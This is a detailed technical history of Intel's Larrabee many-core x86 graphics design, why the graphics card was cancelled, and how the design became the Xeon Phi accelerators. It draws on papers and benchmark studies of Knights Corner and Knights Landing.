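# Intel's Larrabee and Xeon Phi, and the 2015 US Export Block on Tianhe-2

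## How Larrabee was designed to work

Larrabee was Intel's attempt to build a graphics chip out of many small x86 processor cores. x86 is the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's mainstream processors, and most PC and server software is built for it. According to Peddie's *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt* (2022), Intel began the project in 2005. It cancelled the graphics card in 2009–2010, then turned the design into Xeon Phi, a line of accelerators for supercomputers. An accelerator, or coprocessor, is a chip, usually on a card, that does heavy computation for a host processor. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer used tens of thousands of Xeon Phis, and in 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply more.

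The fullest public account of the original design is *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008), a paper that engineers from Intel, RAD Game Tools and Stanford wrote for that year's SIGGRAPH graphics conference. Tom Forsyth, a co-author, notes on the web page *Larrabee information* that the team had to cut the paper to about half its original length. In a fact sheet released with the paper, Intel (2008) promised a first product for PC graphics in 2009 or 2010. It was meant to run existing games through DirectX and OpenGL, the standard programming interfaces for 3D graphics.

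### CPUs, GPUs and small cores

A central processing unit (CPU) runs a few streams of instructions, each as fast as possible. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has to colour thousands of pixels at once, and the time any single pixel takes hardly matters as long as the whole picture is ready in time. According to NVIDIA, the GPU maker, a GPU devotes more of its transistors to processing data than a CPU does, and fewer to flow control and caching (keeping copies of recently used data in fast memory on the chip).

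Much of a modern CPU's control logic serves out-of-order execution. The core looks ahead in the program for instructions that do not depend on one another and runs them early, so that it is seldom idle. An in-order core runs instructions in program order. It does not need this logic, so it is smaller, but it is slower on a single task. According to earlier work that Seiler and colleagues cite, a more complex core needed two to three times the chip area and 2 to 2.5 times the power for a 1.5- to 1.7-fold gain in performance. For work that splits easily into parallel pieces, the same area gives more performance as extra cores, so a many-core chip uses dozens of simple cores instead of a few complex ones.

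The other main element of the design is the vector unit, the part of a core that applies one instruction to several numbers at once, each in its own lane. A wider unit can do more arithmetic per instruction without more of the logic that fetches and decodes instructions.

Intel's architects estimated the combined effect of the two ideas by comparing a Core 2 Duo, then a current PC processor, with a hypothetical processor of about the same area and power. They based its cores on the in-order core of the original Pentium, adding support for four threads and a much wider vector unit to each.

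| | Core 2 Duo | Test design |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 2 out-of-order | 10 in-order |
| Instructions per clock, one stream | 4 | 2 |
| Vector lanes per core | 4 | 16 |
| Shared second-level cache | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Vector operations per clock, whole chip | 8 | 160 |

So the test design had half the Core 2 Duo's peak speed on a single task and twenty times its peak vector throughput. The paper puts the floating-point advantage at forty times, because the new vector unit had a fused multiply-add, one instruction that multiplies and adds and so counts as two operations. Forty is a generous figure. *Larrabee* (Carmean, 2008), a set of slides for the Hot Chips conference by the project's chief architect, lists the Core 2 Duo at 16 vector operations per clock in the same comparison, presumably because it could start a multiply and an add together. That count makes the floating-point advantage twenty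 times. The ten-core chip was only an exercise, with no graphics hardware, and nobody planned to make it.

The design would have worked with any small core that had a wide vector unit, and x86 appealed to Intel partly for cultural reasons. Matt Pharr, who worked there at the time, suggests in *ispc origins* (2018) that executives loved the idea that x86 could do anything, including graphics, without an exotic GPU design. He adds that this seemed reasonable from inside the company for quite a long time. x86 also had practical advantages. The cores supported the full Pentium instruction set, which was enough to run an operating system, and Intel expected that programmers could recompile many existing C and C++ programs and have them run correctly.

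### The core and its vector unit

Larrabee's real core used the same approach. It could start two instructions per clock, one through a main pipeline that accepted every instruction and the other through a smaller secondary pipeline that accepted simple operations such as loads, stores and branches. Fixed rules determined which instructions could pair, so a compiler could arrange the pairs in advance and the chip needed no hardware to find them.

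An in-order core stalls whenever the next instruction needs data that has not arrived. To keep working during these stalls, each Larrabee core held four threads, or separate instruction streams, and switched to another when one stalled. Each thread had its own registers, the small stores that instructions work on directly. The four threads shared a first-level cache of 32 KB for data and 32 KB for instructions, four times what the old Pentium had for its single thread.

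The vector unit took up about a third of the core's area and did most of its arithmetic. It was 512 bits wide, divided into 16 lanes of 32 bits, while the vector instructions in Intel's PC processors at the time were 128 bits wide. It could process 16 single-precision (32-bit) numbers at once, the usual format in graphics, or eight double-precision (64-bit) numbers, the usual format in scientific computing.

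Intel gave Larrabee's vector unit 16 lanes rather than more because wider units are harder to fill. At the edge of a triangle, many of the pixels in a group fall outside it, and the lanes assigned to them do useless work. Early analysis suggested that typical pixel-colouring programs would keep 88% of 16 lanes busy if the unit handled the red components of 16 pixels, then the green, then the blue.

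Branches are a problem when all lanes must execute the same instruction. Suppose a program treats lit pixels one way and shadowed pixels another, and a group of 16 contains both. Larrabee first compared all 16 values and stored the results in a mask, a register with one bit per lane. It then ran the code for lit pixels, writing results only where the mask had a 1, and afterwards ran the code for shadowed pixels with the mask inverted. A mixed group therefore took the time of both branches, but if all 16 pixels were lit or all were shadowed, the program could skip the other branch.

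Memory access raises a similar problem, since the 16 lanes may need data from 16 unrelated places. An ordinary vector load reads consecutive addresses. Larrabee added gather, which loads each lane from its own address, and scatter, which stores each lane to its own address. The cache could usually deliver only one line (a small block of neighbouring data) per clock, so a fully scattered access might take 16 clocks. In many programs the addresses are close together, and the access takes far fewer. In Intel's simulations, basic routines for sparse matrices, whose few nonzero entries are scattered, ran almost three times as fast with hardware gather and scatter as with the same work done in software.

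Game programmers contributed a good deal to these instructions. Michael Abrash, a programmer at RAD Game Tools known for his work on *Quake*, had gone to Intel with ideas for vector instructions that would speed up software graphics, and Real-Time Rendering's *Connections* traces Larrabee's start to that conversation. The instructions outlasted the graphics card, and Intel later brought them into its mainstream processors as AVX-512.

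The peak speed of such a chip is simple to work out. Its unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, and the formula is

peak FLOPS = cores × lanes × 2 × clock rate

where the 2 stands for the fused multiply-add. One core at 1 GHz gives 1 × 16 × 2 × 1 billion, or 32 GFLOPS (billion FLOPS) in single precision. A chip with 32 cores at 2 GHz would reach 2,048 GFLOPS, about 2 TFLOPS. In double precision, with eight lanes, both figures halve. The formula assumes that every lane of every core completes a multiply-add on every clock, and real programs fall short of that, often by a lot.

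### Shared memory on a ring

Cache coherence, hardware that keeps all cores' copies of the same data consistent, was the feature that most separated Larrabee from the GPUs of 2008. Dozens of cores are hard to program if those copies differ. On Nvidia's GeForce 8, each group of eight small processors shared a 16 KB memory that the programmer had to fill explicitly. To pass data to another group, the program had to write it to the card's slower main memory. On Larrabee, a program could read and write ordinary addresses, and the hardware moved the data.

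Each core had a 256 KB share of the chip's second-level (L2) cache. All the cores could read their own shares quickly and at the same time, and several shares could hold copies of the same data. When a core wrote to such data, the hardware flushed the old copies from the other shares. The cores, the memory controllers and the graphics hardware were connected by a ring 512 bits wide in each direction. For chips with more than 16 cores, Intel planned to link several short rings together.

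When a core misses in its own cache, it needs to find out which other caches hold a copy of the data. Carmean explains that checking every other cache on each miss would crowd the ring with traffic. A central directory of what every cache contains removes most of that traffic, but all the cores then queue to use it. Larrabee therefore split the directory into pieces around the ring and used the memory address to pick which piece to check. Locks, which keep other cores away from data that one core is changing, were still a problem. A lock that many cores competed for had to travel around the ring from one core to the next, and the slides list a fix only as a future enhancement.

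### Drawing triangles in software

Games describe a scene as many triangles. To draw one, a graphics chip calculates where its corners fall on the screen and then works out which pixels it covers, which is called rasterisation. It runs a small program, a shader, to colour each of those pixels, usually by looking up a texture (an image wrapped over the surface). Finally it checks whether something nearer hides the pixel and blends the colour into the picture. By 2008 programmers could write their own code for the corners and the colouring, but rasterisation and blending still ran mostly on fixed circuits, and changing what those could do meant designing a new chip.

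Larrabee did nearly all of it in software. The main exception was texture filtering, which averages neighbouring points of a texture to get a smooth colour. Intel estimated that this would take the cores 12 times as long as dedicated circuits, and 40 times as long if they also had to decompress the texture. Textures mostly use 8-bit colour values, which fill only part of a 32-bit lane, and filtering reads 2×2 squares that rarely line up with the way a cache stores data. So Larrabee had texture units much like those of any GPU. The cores sent them commands and received the results through the L2 cache.

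The rest of the renderer works by dividing the screen into square tiles. In the first phase, each core takes a batch of triangles, calculates their screen positions, and adds each triangle to a list, or bin, for every tile it touches, with a number that records the original order. Once all the triangles are in their bins, the second phase starts. Each core takes a tile, loads its pixels into the core's share of the L2 cache, draws every triangle in the bin, and writes the finished tile back to memory. The chip therefore reads each pixel from memory once and writes it once, however many triangles overlap there. Because only one core draws each tile, the cores rarely have to wait for one another.

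The size of a tile depends on each core's share of the cache, which is 256 KB. A tile of 128 × 128 pixels with 32-bit colour and 32-bit depth (the distance used to determine which objects hide others) needs 8 bytes per pixel, or 128 KB in total, which is half of that share. Formats with more data per pixel need smaller tiles, so more triangles cross a tile border and have to be processed twice. In the games Intel examined, this added less than 5% to the number of triangles.

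According to the 2008 paper, Larrabee drew the triangles within each tile in the order the game submitted them, so that existing games would behave as their programmers expected. Peddie calls the method deferred rendering, but that term refers to less conventional designs that work out which surfaces are visible before colouring anything.

Rasterisation looked like the step least suited to software. In *Rasterization on Larrabee*, an article sponsored by Intel, Abrash (2009) writes that the programmers at first assumed Larrabee would have a hardware rasteriser. Eric Sprangle, one of the hardware architects, kept asking whether vector code could do the job. The programmers eventually got so irritated that they tried to prove it could not by writing the code, but their attempted proof failed almost at once.

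Their method starts from an equation for each edge of the triangle. Its value is negative for points on the triangle's side of the edge and positive for points on the other side. Abrash's example is an edge from (12, 8) to (4, 24), whose equation simplifies to 2x + y, with x and y measured from (12, 8). At (12, 16) this gives 0 + 8 = 8, so that point is outside the edge. At (4, 12) it gives −16 + 4 = −12, so that point is inside. A pixel belongs to the triangle if it is inside all three edges.

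Testing every pixel would be wasteful, and the trick is to test whole blocks by their corners. If the corner with the lowest value is still positive, the entire block is outside that edge and the triangle misses it. If the corner with the highest value is negative, the entire block is inside that edge. Larrabee applied these tests sixteen at a time, one per lane:

1. It splits a 64×64 tile into 16 blocks of 16×16 pixels and tests them all together. For each edge, one vector addition produces the 16 corner values and one comparison checks their signs.
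2. Blocks outside any edge drop out. Blocks inside all three edges go straight to colouring, with no further tests.
3. It splits each remaining block into 16 blocks of 4×4 pixels and repeats the tests.
4. For each 4×4 block that the triangle only partly covers, it tests the 16 pixels themselves. The result is a 16-bit mask of the covered pixels.

The corner tests reject a block only if it lies wholly outside one of the triangle's edges, so some empty blocks pass. In Abrash's worked example, the triangle fits inside a single 16×16 block, but three empty blocks also pass the first round. The later rounds eliminate everything in those three.

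Abrash concedes that software will never equal a dedicated rasteriser in peak speed or power efficiency for a given area of silicon. The argument for software is that a dedicated rasteriser is idle much of the time, while a general-purpose core can switch between rasterising and colouring pixels. Intel's figures give this some support. Rasterisation took 3.2% of the rendering time in two of the three games it studied and 20.1% in the third, *F.E.A.R.*, with its elaborate shadows. Circuits large enough for *F.E.A.R.* would have been mostly idle in the other two. Ordering was another problem, because GPUs of the day put all triangles back into sequence in a single queue before rasterising them, and such a queue works less well as the number of cores grows.

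This defence depends on rasterisation staying a small part of the work. Loop and Eisenacher (2009) questioned whether it would once chips began splitting surfaces into ever more triangles on the fly. They proposed sorting the curved patches, rather than the tiny triangles made from them, into tiles. Their worry was reasonable, and Intel's tests could not settle it because they used games written for the older DirectX 9.

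### What the simulations found

Intel simulated the chip to get these results because it had no actual chip to measure when it published them. The engineers recorded the drawing commands of three games, *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*, *F.E.A.R.* and *Gears of War*, at 1600×1200 pixels, and picked 25 widely spaced frames from each. They ran the frames through a model of the renderer to check that the pictures came out right and to get a first, deliberately pessimistic estimate of performance. Then they wrote the most time-consuming parts in assembly code, timed these on simulators that count every clock cycle, and fed the timings back into the model. They repeated this until the detailed simulators had covered 90% of the cycles in a frame.

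*Half-Life 2: Episode Two* needed about 10 cores at 1 GHz to run at 60 frames per second, and the other two games needed about 25 each. By the peak formula, that is 320 and 800 GFLOPS. A 32-core chip at 2 GHz would equal 64 such cores, so on paper it had more than twice the capacity any of the three games needed.

But the engineers had simulated a single core and assumed that speed would rise in proportion to the number of cores. A separate test of how evenly the work spread across cores partly supports that assumption. When the number of cores rose from 8 to 48, the games fell 7% to 10% short of a proportional gain, and using smaller batches of triangles reduced the shortfall for *F.E.A.R.* to 2%. But Intel let memory bandwidth and texture speed grow with the number of cores in this test, which adds expense and power consumption on a real card. It also did not simulate competition for locks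 over multiple frames, arguing that there were too few locks to matter.

Intel calculated that tiling reduced memory traffic in every frame it analyzed. Drawing triangles immediately, as ordinary GPUs did, moved 2.4 to 7 times as much data in *F.E.A.R.*, 1.5 to 2.6 times as much in *Gears of War* and 1.6 to 1.8 times as much in *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*. The comparison seems fair to the immediate method, since Intel assumed it had large caches and a perfect version of a standard technique for skipping hidden pixels. It is less clear how much memory limits affected the frame-rate figures. Seiler and colleagues write in one place that the simulators included these limits, and in another that the studies measured computing speed unrestricted by memory bandwidth.

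More importantly, the paper has no frame rates from a competing graphics card and no power measurements. It shows that a software renderer could spread its work well over many x86 cores. But simulations of Larrabee alone could not show whether the result was faster than a GPU of the same size and price, which a buyer would have wanted to know.

Intel also simulated Larrabee on work outside ordinary game graphics, including physics, medical imaging, financial analysis and the matrix routines common in scientific computing, and found that much of it scaled well, in some tests to 64 cores. In ray tracing, which follows individual light rays through a scene, eight Xeon server cores at 2.6 GHz needed 4.6 times as many clock cycles as eight Larrabee cores. Because Larrabee's nominal clock in that test was only 1 GHz, it was about 1.8 times as fast in actual time.

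## Why the graphics card was cancelled and became the Knights Corner accelerator

In November 2009, Intel demonstrated a working Larrabee chip at the supercomputing conference SC09. The demonstration used SGEMM, a non-gaming benchmark that multiplies large matrices in single precision, and the chip reached 1 TFLOPS on matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000. Peddie mentions "a little clock tweaking" in his history for the IEEE Computer Society. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported that the chip passed 1 TFLOPS only after Intel overclocked it (ran it above its rated speed).

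According to the review site AnandTech, Larrabee's measured 1 TFLOPS was close to the theoretical peak performance of NVIDIA's GT200 and AMD's RV770. Comparing a measured result with theoretical peaks understates Larrabee's relative performance. But NVIDIA and AMD were already replacing those GPUs with Fermi and Cypress, and an Intel card would have had to compete with these.

On 4 December Intel cancelled the product. A spokesman, Nick Knupffer, said that "Larrabee silicon and software development are behind where we hoped to be." After speaking to him, AnandTech reported that the cancellation also covered a planned version for high-performance computing. Intel would give the chip to software developers and keep working on a successor. In a talk at Stanford the next month, Forsyth said that the first chip "isn't as cool as we hoped" and that no one would buy it. Greg Pfister, who writes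 about parallel computing, reported the talk in *The Problem with Larrabee* (2010).

Intel gave up on the successor as a graphics card on 25 May 2010. Bill Kircos, a public relations director, wrote on the company's blog that it would not sell a discrete (separate) graphics chip, "at least in the short-term". Smith (2010) reported in *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU, Will Not Bring a Discrete Graphics Product* that Intel would put more money into the graphics circuits inside its ordinary processors and develop the many-core design for high-performance computing.

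### Testing the explanations

Larrabee was late, partly because of how Intel designed the chip. Forsyth has since written that it was one of Intel's first and largest trials of automated synthesis, in which software turns a description of a circuit into a layout, and that there were "lots of teething problems". But the delay alone doesn't explain why Intel dropped the graphics card altogether, since a successor could have been on time.

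Smith says Intel cancelled the graphics card because it could not make Larrabee competitive in DirectX and OpenGL, but gives no frame rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. The software did work. PC Perspective, summarising a 2016 blog post by Forsyth, describes a program running on the card that provided the features of DirectX 11 and handled hundreds of games.

Making Larrabee fast was harder. Forsyth said at Stanford that it was good that the chip could run 20 different rendering pipelines on the same hardware, but bad that it had to. He talked of shipping a renderer tuned for a popular new game six months after the game came out. Pfister took this as a sign that performance would be marginal without constant tuning, and pointed out that game studios write for the hardware most players already own.

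At Intel's developer conference that autumn, someone asked Intel's Thomas Piazza whether a Larrabee graphics part would ever appear. "I don't think so," he replied, calling it impractical to do all the functions in software. TechRadar, in *Intel: Larrabee was 'impractical'*, put his answer under a heading about performance per watt. Abrash defended the software rasteriser on the grounds that dedicated circuits sit idle much of the time. That argument is weaker when heat or battery life is the limit, because an idle circuit wastes silicon but little power.

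Pfister put much of the blame on memory bandwidth. By his account, Forsyth wanted every thread to be able to read 2 bytes per clock. Even with 25 cores, four threads each and a 1 GHz clock, that comes to 200 GB per second, about twice the estimate then current for Fermi. Pfister may have overstated the requirement, because Forsyth's example, in which ten instructions take five clocks and get ten bytes, sounds more like a limit for a whole core. A 32-core chip at 1.2 GHz would then need only 77 GB per second. Joe Curley, Intel's marketing director for technical computing, told Pfister in an interview published on the same blog as *MIC and the Knights* (2011) that the design relied on its caches and needed less bandwidth than Pfister thought. But he conceded that the chip's 256-bit memory bus was very narrow for a graphics processor.

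AMD and NVIDIA had argued that x86 itself would hold Larrabee back, a handicap Smith calls the "x86-tax". The extra logic for x86 instructions was small. In a later chip, Knights Corner, it took up less than 2% of the area of a core and its L2 cache, according to Charlie Demerjian's SemiAccurate report (2012) on Intel's presentation of the chip. But Thomas Ryan, also at SemiAccurate (2011), wrote that Intel could not make whole x86 cores small enough or fast enough to match a GPU's graphics performance, or keep their power consumption under control. Cache coherence added further overhead, but no published figure isolates its effect on game performance.

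Management's attachment to x86, which Pharr describes, explains why Intel persisted. He recalls a hardware architect repeatedly telling developers that they could recompile their existing C programs and get several TFLOPS. Pharr and other programmers objected that, apart from the compiler for DirectX and OpenGL shaders, there was no good way to write code for the vector unit. A program that didn't use the unit ran at a sixteenth of the chip's potential. Pharr attributes the graphics card's cancellation to other causes: late hardware, a late software rasteriser and a market that had moved to battery-powered devices, where Larrabee was less efficient than an ordinary GPU.

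Power efficiency is the best supported of these explanations. Pharr and Piazza both saw the problem from inside Intel, and it would have affected the next chip as much as the first. Intel also had a commercial reason to stop. Peddie notes that sales of discrete GPUs were growing slowly, that graphics built into processors was taking the cheaper end of the market, and that Intel would have entered as the third supplier.

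Forsyth disputes that Larrabee failed. He argues in his 2016 post, *Why Didn't Larrabee Fail?*, that high-performance computing was a main aim of the project and that Xeon Phi achieved it. *Larrabee GPU designer is joining Intel’s graphics team under Raja Koduri*, by Lilly, quotes him calling Larrabee "a pretty huge success", though he had mixed feelings about the loss of the graphics version. Intel had presented Larrabee from the start as suitable for scientific computing too, but it had promised a graphics product first, and in 2009 it cancelled both the graphics and computing versions.

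That first chip was also poorly equipped for supercomputers. The Register's *Intel Larrabee letdown leaves HPC to Nvidia's Fermi* listed error-correcting memory, decent double-precision speed and lower power consumption as requirements for a successor, since demonstration boards reportedly used 300 watts. Forsyth's argument applies better to the architecture than to the product Intel had announced.

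### From Knights Ferry to Knights Corner

About a week after Kircos's post, Intel introduced the Knights family at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg and renamed the architecture Many Integrated Core (MIC). The first card, Knights Ferry, had 32 cores at 1.2 GHz and 1–2 GB of graphics memory. Halfhill (2010) wrote in *Intel Adapts Larrabee for HPC* that the card was apparently for developers, not customers. Knights Ferry reused the first Larrabee chip. Peddie quotes Forsyth as saying that the Larrabee and Knights cards used the "exact same chip", and that the only physical difference he could recall was a missing DVI connector, the socket for a monitor.

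Knights Ferry had a theoretical peak of 32 × 16 × 2 × 1.2 billion operations per second, or 1,229 GFLOPS in single precision. Curley said it had reached 960 GFLOPS on SGEMM, 78% of the peak. At the same efficiency, a 1.25 GHz clock would be enough for 1 TFLOPS, so the overclocking at SC09 may have been slight.

Sources disagree about whether its successor, Knights Corner, was still a graphics chip. In a 2016 post quoted by the collector yjfy in *Feast of Intel Larrabee* (2022), Forsyth called it "literally the same chip" as the second Larrabee. He wrote that the texture units and video output were still on the silicon, but that Intel did not test them or switch them on. Ryan wrote in 2011 that Knights Corner had no GPU functions, and Demerjian wrote in 2012 that Intel had removed the display controllers.

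Ryan's statement is compatible with Forsyth's if it refers to what a customer could use. Demerjian's contradicts Forsyth's, but Forsyth worked on the chip and some physical evidence supports him. The collector bought a Knights Corner evaluation board that has a DVI connector and a chip dated to late 2011. The board showed no picture, and the computer recognised it only as a coprocessor, as one would expect if the graphics circuits were present but turned off. Forsyth is probably right, although only an examination of the silicon could prove it. SemiAccurate also calls the chip "Larrabee 3", but Demerjian counts an abandoned second version that Forsyth's numbering omits.

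Knights Corner went on sale as the first Xeon Phi. In *Intel's Knights Landing*, a talk at the physics laboratory CERN, Nowak (2014) dates it to 2012 and lists 61 cores and 16 GB of memory. Some models had fewer cores and less memory.

| | Knights Ferry | Knights Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 45 nm | 22 nm |
| Cores | 32 | 57–61 |
| Clock rate | 1.2 GHz | 1–1.2 GHz |
| L2 cache per core | 256 KB | 512 KB |
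| Memory on the card | 1–2 GB | 6–16 GB |
| Peak, single precision | 1.2 TFLOPS | about 2 TFLOPS |

Knights Corner had a peak double-precision performance of about 1 TFLOPS. The card plugged into a host computer through PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, and ran its own copy of Linux, so a user could log in to it from the host as if it were another machine on the network. Programmers had to recompile the host's programs to run them on the card because its vector instructions were incompatible with those of Intel's other processors.

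### Running a program on the card

Programmers could use the card in two main ways. In native mode, the programmer compiled the whole program for the card, copied it over and started it there. In offload mode, the program ran on the host, and the programmer marked the loops to send to the card, along with their data.

Fang, Varbanescu and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Intel Xeon Phi*, measured how programs spent their time on a 60-core card. Several of them worked at China's National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2. The PCI Express connection carried up to 7 GB per second, or 875 million double-precision numbers, while the card could do 1,008 billion operations per second. To keep the card busy, a program therefore had to do more than 1,100 operations on each number it sent. A program that added two long lists, with one operation per result, would spend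 nearly all its time on transfers.

Native mode avoided most of these transfers, but a program still needed enough threads to keep each core busy. A core could not start instructions from the same thread on two consecutive clock cycles, so a single thread could use at most half of the core's cycles. Arithmetic instructions also took four cycles to finish. If each one depended on the result of the one before, the core needed all four of its threads to stay busy. With 240 threads running only multiply-adds, Fang and colleagues reached 1,008 GFLOPS, the full theoretical peak in double precision.

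Measured memory bandwidth fell far short of the theoretical peak of 320 GB per second. The card read at 164 GB per second and wrote at 76, or 120 with special store instructions. Keeping the caches coherent also slowed access when cores shared data. When many threads read the same data at once, bandwidth fell to about a third of what a single thread got alone, and Fang and colleagues suspected that requests were queuing at the directories that track the caches.

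The largest potential performance loss came from underusing the vector unit. Code that used only one of its eight lanes lost seven-eighths of the double-precision peak, and using all eight depended on the compiler or the programmer.

### Was recompiling enough?

Recompiling usually got a program running. Intel's James Reinders told Pfister about a port that took four days, one to recompile the program and three to make it use the vector unit.

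*First experiences with the Intel MIC architecture at LRZ* (Weinberg and Allalen, 2013) compares a 57-core Knights Corner card at a supercomputing centre in Munich with its host, which had 16 Intel Sandy Bridge cores. The card's double-precision peak was three times the host's, 1 TFLOPS against 333 GFLOPS. With Intel's own mathematics library, it multiplied dense matrices at 714 GFLOPS, 2.3 times as fast as the host. When multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, it beat the host only on the largest inputs, by a factor of 2.5. It was considerably slower than the host at the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies.

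Weinberg and Allalen found it "extremely simple" to get code running, but good performance usually required hard manual tuning because Intel's compiler failed to vectorise the code automatically. Their centre had been testing Intel's prototypes with Intel's support since 2010, so the review was not hostile.

The card did better in *Performance Evaluation of Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on Intel Xeon Phi* (Saule, Kaya and Çatalyürek, 2013). Saule and colleagues multiplied each of 22 sparse matrices by a vector on a pre-release 61-core Xeon Phi, two dual-processor Xeon machines and two NVIDIA accelerators, the Tesla C2050 and K20. The Xeon Phi was fastest on 12 matrices, a GPU on nine and a Xeon machine on one. The compiler vectorised ordinary C++ code, which is close to what Intel had promised. But the card reached at most 22 GFLOPS, about 2% of its peak, because its cores spent most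 of their time waiting for memory. When the researchers multiplied each matrix by 16 vectors at once, the card was fastest on 14 matrices and reached 128 GFLOPS. Vectorising that code by hand doubled its speed in many cases.

Teodoro and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of Intel Xeon Phi, GPU, and CPU*, reported less favourable results for irregular work. In software that analyses microscope images, the Xeon Phi matched or sometimes beat a GPU when the program read memory in a regular pattern, but GPUs were significantly more efficient when the pattern was irregular. The two studies can be reconciled, because Saule and colleagues got their best results when the nonzero entries in a row were close together, so that one line of cache could fill several lanes.

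Unvectorised code could be very slow. *Code Optimization on Kepler GPUs and Xeon Phi* (2014) reports that a solver for large systems of equations ran at 6 GFLOPS on a Xeon Phi, a sixteenth of its speed on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black graphics card. The program had not yet been properly vectorised, and it also lost time by running as 200 separate processes. These problems make the result a poor measure of the hardware's capability, though it is still a fair test of the idea that recompiling was enough.

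Careful rewriting did not always fill the vector lanes either. In *A hybrid algorithm for parallel molecular dynamics simulations*, Mangiardi and Meyer (2016) reorganised a program that simulates the motion of atoms so that the compiler could vectorise its main loops. Vectorising made the program 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast on Knights Corner, where the ideal was eight times. In most of the simulations, the vectorised program spent the largest part of its time fetching and storing data for neighbouring atoms, because those data are scattered in memory and slow to access even with gather and scatter instructions.

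This work reduced the advantage that x86 was supposed to have over GPUs. *Splotch* (2016), which draws images from astrophysical data, needed little change to its basic algorithms for the Xeon Phi, and some parts ran nine times as fast as on a dual-processor Xeon machine. But its programmers judged the total time and effort comparable to those of a GPU version.

Intel's own server processors were also catching up. In *The Vectorization of the Tersoff Multi-Body Potential* (2016), another study of simulated atoms, a single Knights Corner card was faster than a server with Sandy Bridge processors but slower than one with newer Haswell processors.

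## Knights Landing, the cancelled Knights Hill and the end of Xeon Phi

Intel's second Xeon Phi, Knights Landing, came out in June 2016. Unlike the Knights Corner card, it was a processor that could start an ordinary operating system and run a computer by itself. In *Knights Landing* (2016), Sodani, Gramunt and colleagues, the chip's architects at Intel, give the card's PCI Express bottleneck as the main reason for the change. Intel also planned a card version but never put it on general sale.

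A processor that boots by itself has to run system libraries and debugging tools, and customers would not want to recompile all of those for one chip. Intel therefore made Knights Landing run existing programs for its Xeon server processors unchanged. Booting by itself also meant that the chip had to run whole applications, including the parts that can only run on one thread, so it needed a faster core.

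### A new core and a mesh

Larrabee's architects had chosen in-order cores because they were small. For Knights Landing, Intel used a heavily modified out-of-order core from Atom, its line of low-power processors. Each core still held four threads, but they shared a limit of 72 instructions in progress. A single thread could use all 72, two threads got 36 each, and three or four threads got 18 each. According to Sodani and colleagues, Knights Landing was about three times as fast as Knights Corner on both ordinary and vector code.

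Each Knights Landing core had two 512-bit vector units, while each Knights Corner core had one. The cores sat in pairs called tiles, and each pair shared 1 MB of L2 cache. The chip had 38 tiles but used at most 36, so Intel could still sell it if one or two were faulty. *MILC staggered conjugate gradient performance on Intel KNL* (2016) lists models with 64 to 72 cores.

For a 68-core model at 1.4 GHz, the double-precision peak is

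68 cores × 2 units × 8 lanes × 2 × 1.4 GHz = 3,046 GFLOPS

or about 3 TFLOPS, and the single-precision peak is twice that. Counting only one vector unit per core gives half the correct figure. But even 3 TFLOPS is optimistic, because the chip lowers its clock by 200 MHz under heavy vector load. At 1.2 GHz the peak is 2,611 GFLOPS.

Intel replaced Larrabee's ring with a mesh, a grid of connections on which a message travels vertically to the correct row and then horizontally to its destination. The mesh shortened the average trip and could carry more data. Intel again split the cache directory into pieces, now one per tile.

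A core, the directory entry it needed and the memory holding the data could be far apart on the chip. Quadrant mode kept the directory entry and the memory it covered in the same quarter of the chip, which saved time without software changes. Intel recommended this mode for ordinary use, according to *Energy-efficiency evaluation of Intel KNL for HPC workloads* (2018). Another mode could keep the requesting core in the same quarter too, but only if the program stored its data near the cores that used it.

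### Three ways to use the fast memory

Knights Landing had two kinds of memory. Up to 16 GB of MCDRAM, made of stacked memory chips, sat inside the processor package, and up to 384 GB of DDR4, the standard server memory of the time, sat outside it. Sodani and colleagues give bandwidths of more than 450 GB per second for MCDRAM and more than 90 for DDR4. The operator chose one of three ways to combine them when starting the machine.

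In cache mode, the default, the hardware kept copies of recently used DDR4 data in MCDRAM, with no work needed from programmers. If the data was not in MCDRAM, the request went on to DDR4 after a wasted lookup. The cache was also direct-mapped, meaning that the data at each address could go in only one place. Data at two addresses 16 GB apart had to use the same place, even if the rest of the cache was empty. *Exploring the Performance Benefit of Hybrid Memory System on HPC Environments* (2017) warns that this can cause extra misses, while Sodani and colleagues argue that such a large cache makes them insignificant in most cases.

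Flat mode made both kinds of memory available as ordinary memory at different addresses. Programs used DDR4 by default, so the programmer had to work out which arrays needed MCDRAM's bandwidth. A C programmer then allocated those arrays with `hbw_malloc` instead of `malloc`, and a Fortran programmer labelled them FASTMEM. A program that fitted into 16 GB needed no changes, because a standard Linux command could force all its data into MCDRAM.

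Hybrid mode used a quarter or half of the MCDRAM as cache and let programmers choose what to store in the rest. It suited programs with a few heavily used arrays and a lot of other data. Changing the split required a new firmware setting and a reboot, which is awkward on a supercomputer that many users share.

### What the chip achieved

*Beyond 16GB* (2017) measured performance when a program's data outgrew the fast memory, MCDRAM. On Stream Triad, a benchmark that does simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers, MCDRAM delivered 314 GB per second in flat mode and 291 in cache mode, against 60.8 for DDR4. These figures are well below Intel's, but MCDRAM was still about five times as fast as DDR4.

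The study then ran three programs that repeatedly update every point of a grid from its neighbours, which memory bandwidth usually limits. For small problems, cache mode saved the programmer work and was only slightly slower than flat mode. At 48 GB, three times the size of the cache, the two versions of a fluid-dynamics benchmark called CloverLeaf fell to 36% and 45% of their earlier speed, and a third program, OpenSBLI, fell to 59%. At that size, OpenSBLI got only 50 GB per second, less than DDR4 alone delivered on Stream.

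Sodani and colleagues compared a pre-production Knights Landing with one Xeon processor of the Haswell generation:

| Work | Speed relative to Haswell | Speed per watt relative to Haswell |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack (dense linear algebra) | 3.7× | 2.5× |
| Stream (memory bandwidth) | 8× | 5.5× |
| Scientific, financial and machine-learning programs | 2–5.3× | 1.3–3.6× |
| General-purpose benchmarks | 1.2–1.7× | 0.8–1.1× |

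Intel seems to have based the energy figures on rated power rather than measured consumption. It rated Knights Landing at 215 watts and the Xeon at 145, and dividing each speed by the ratio of those ratings gives almost exactly the figures in the last column. Knights Landing's rating included its MCDRAM, but the Xeon's included no main memory, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Knights Landing.

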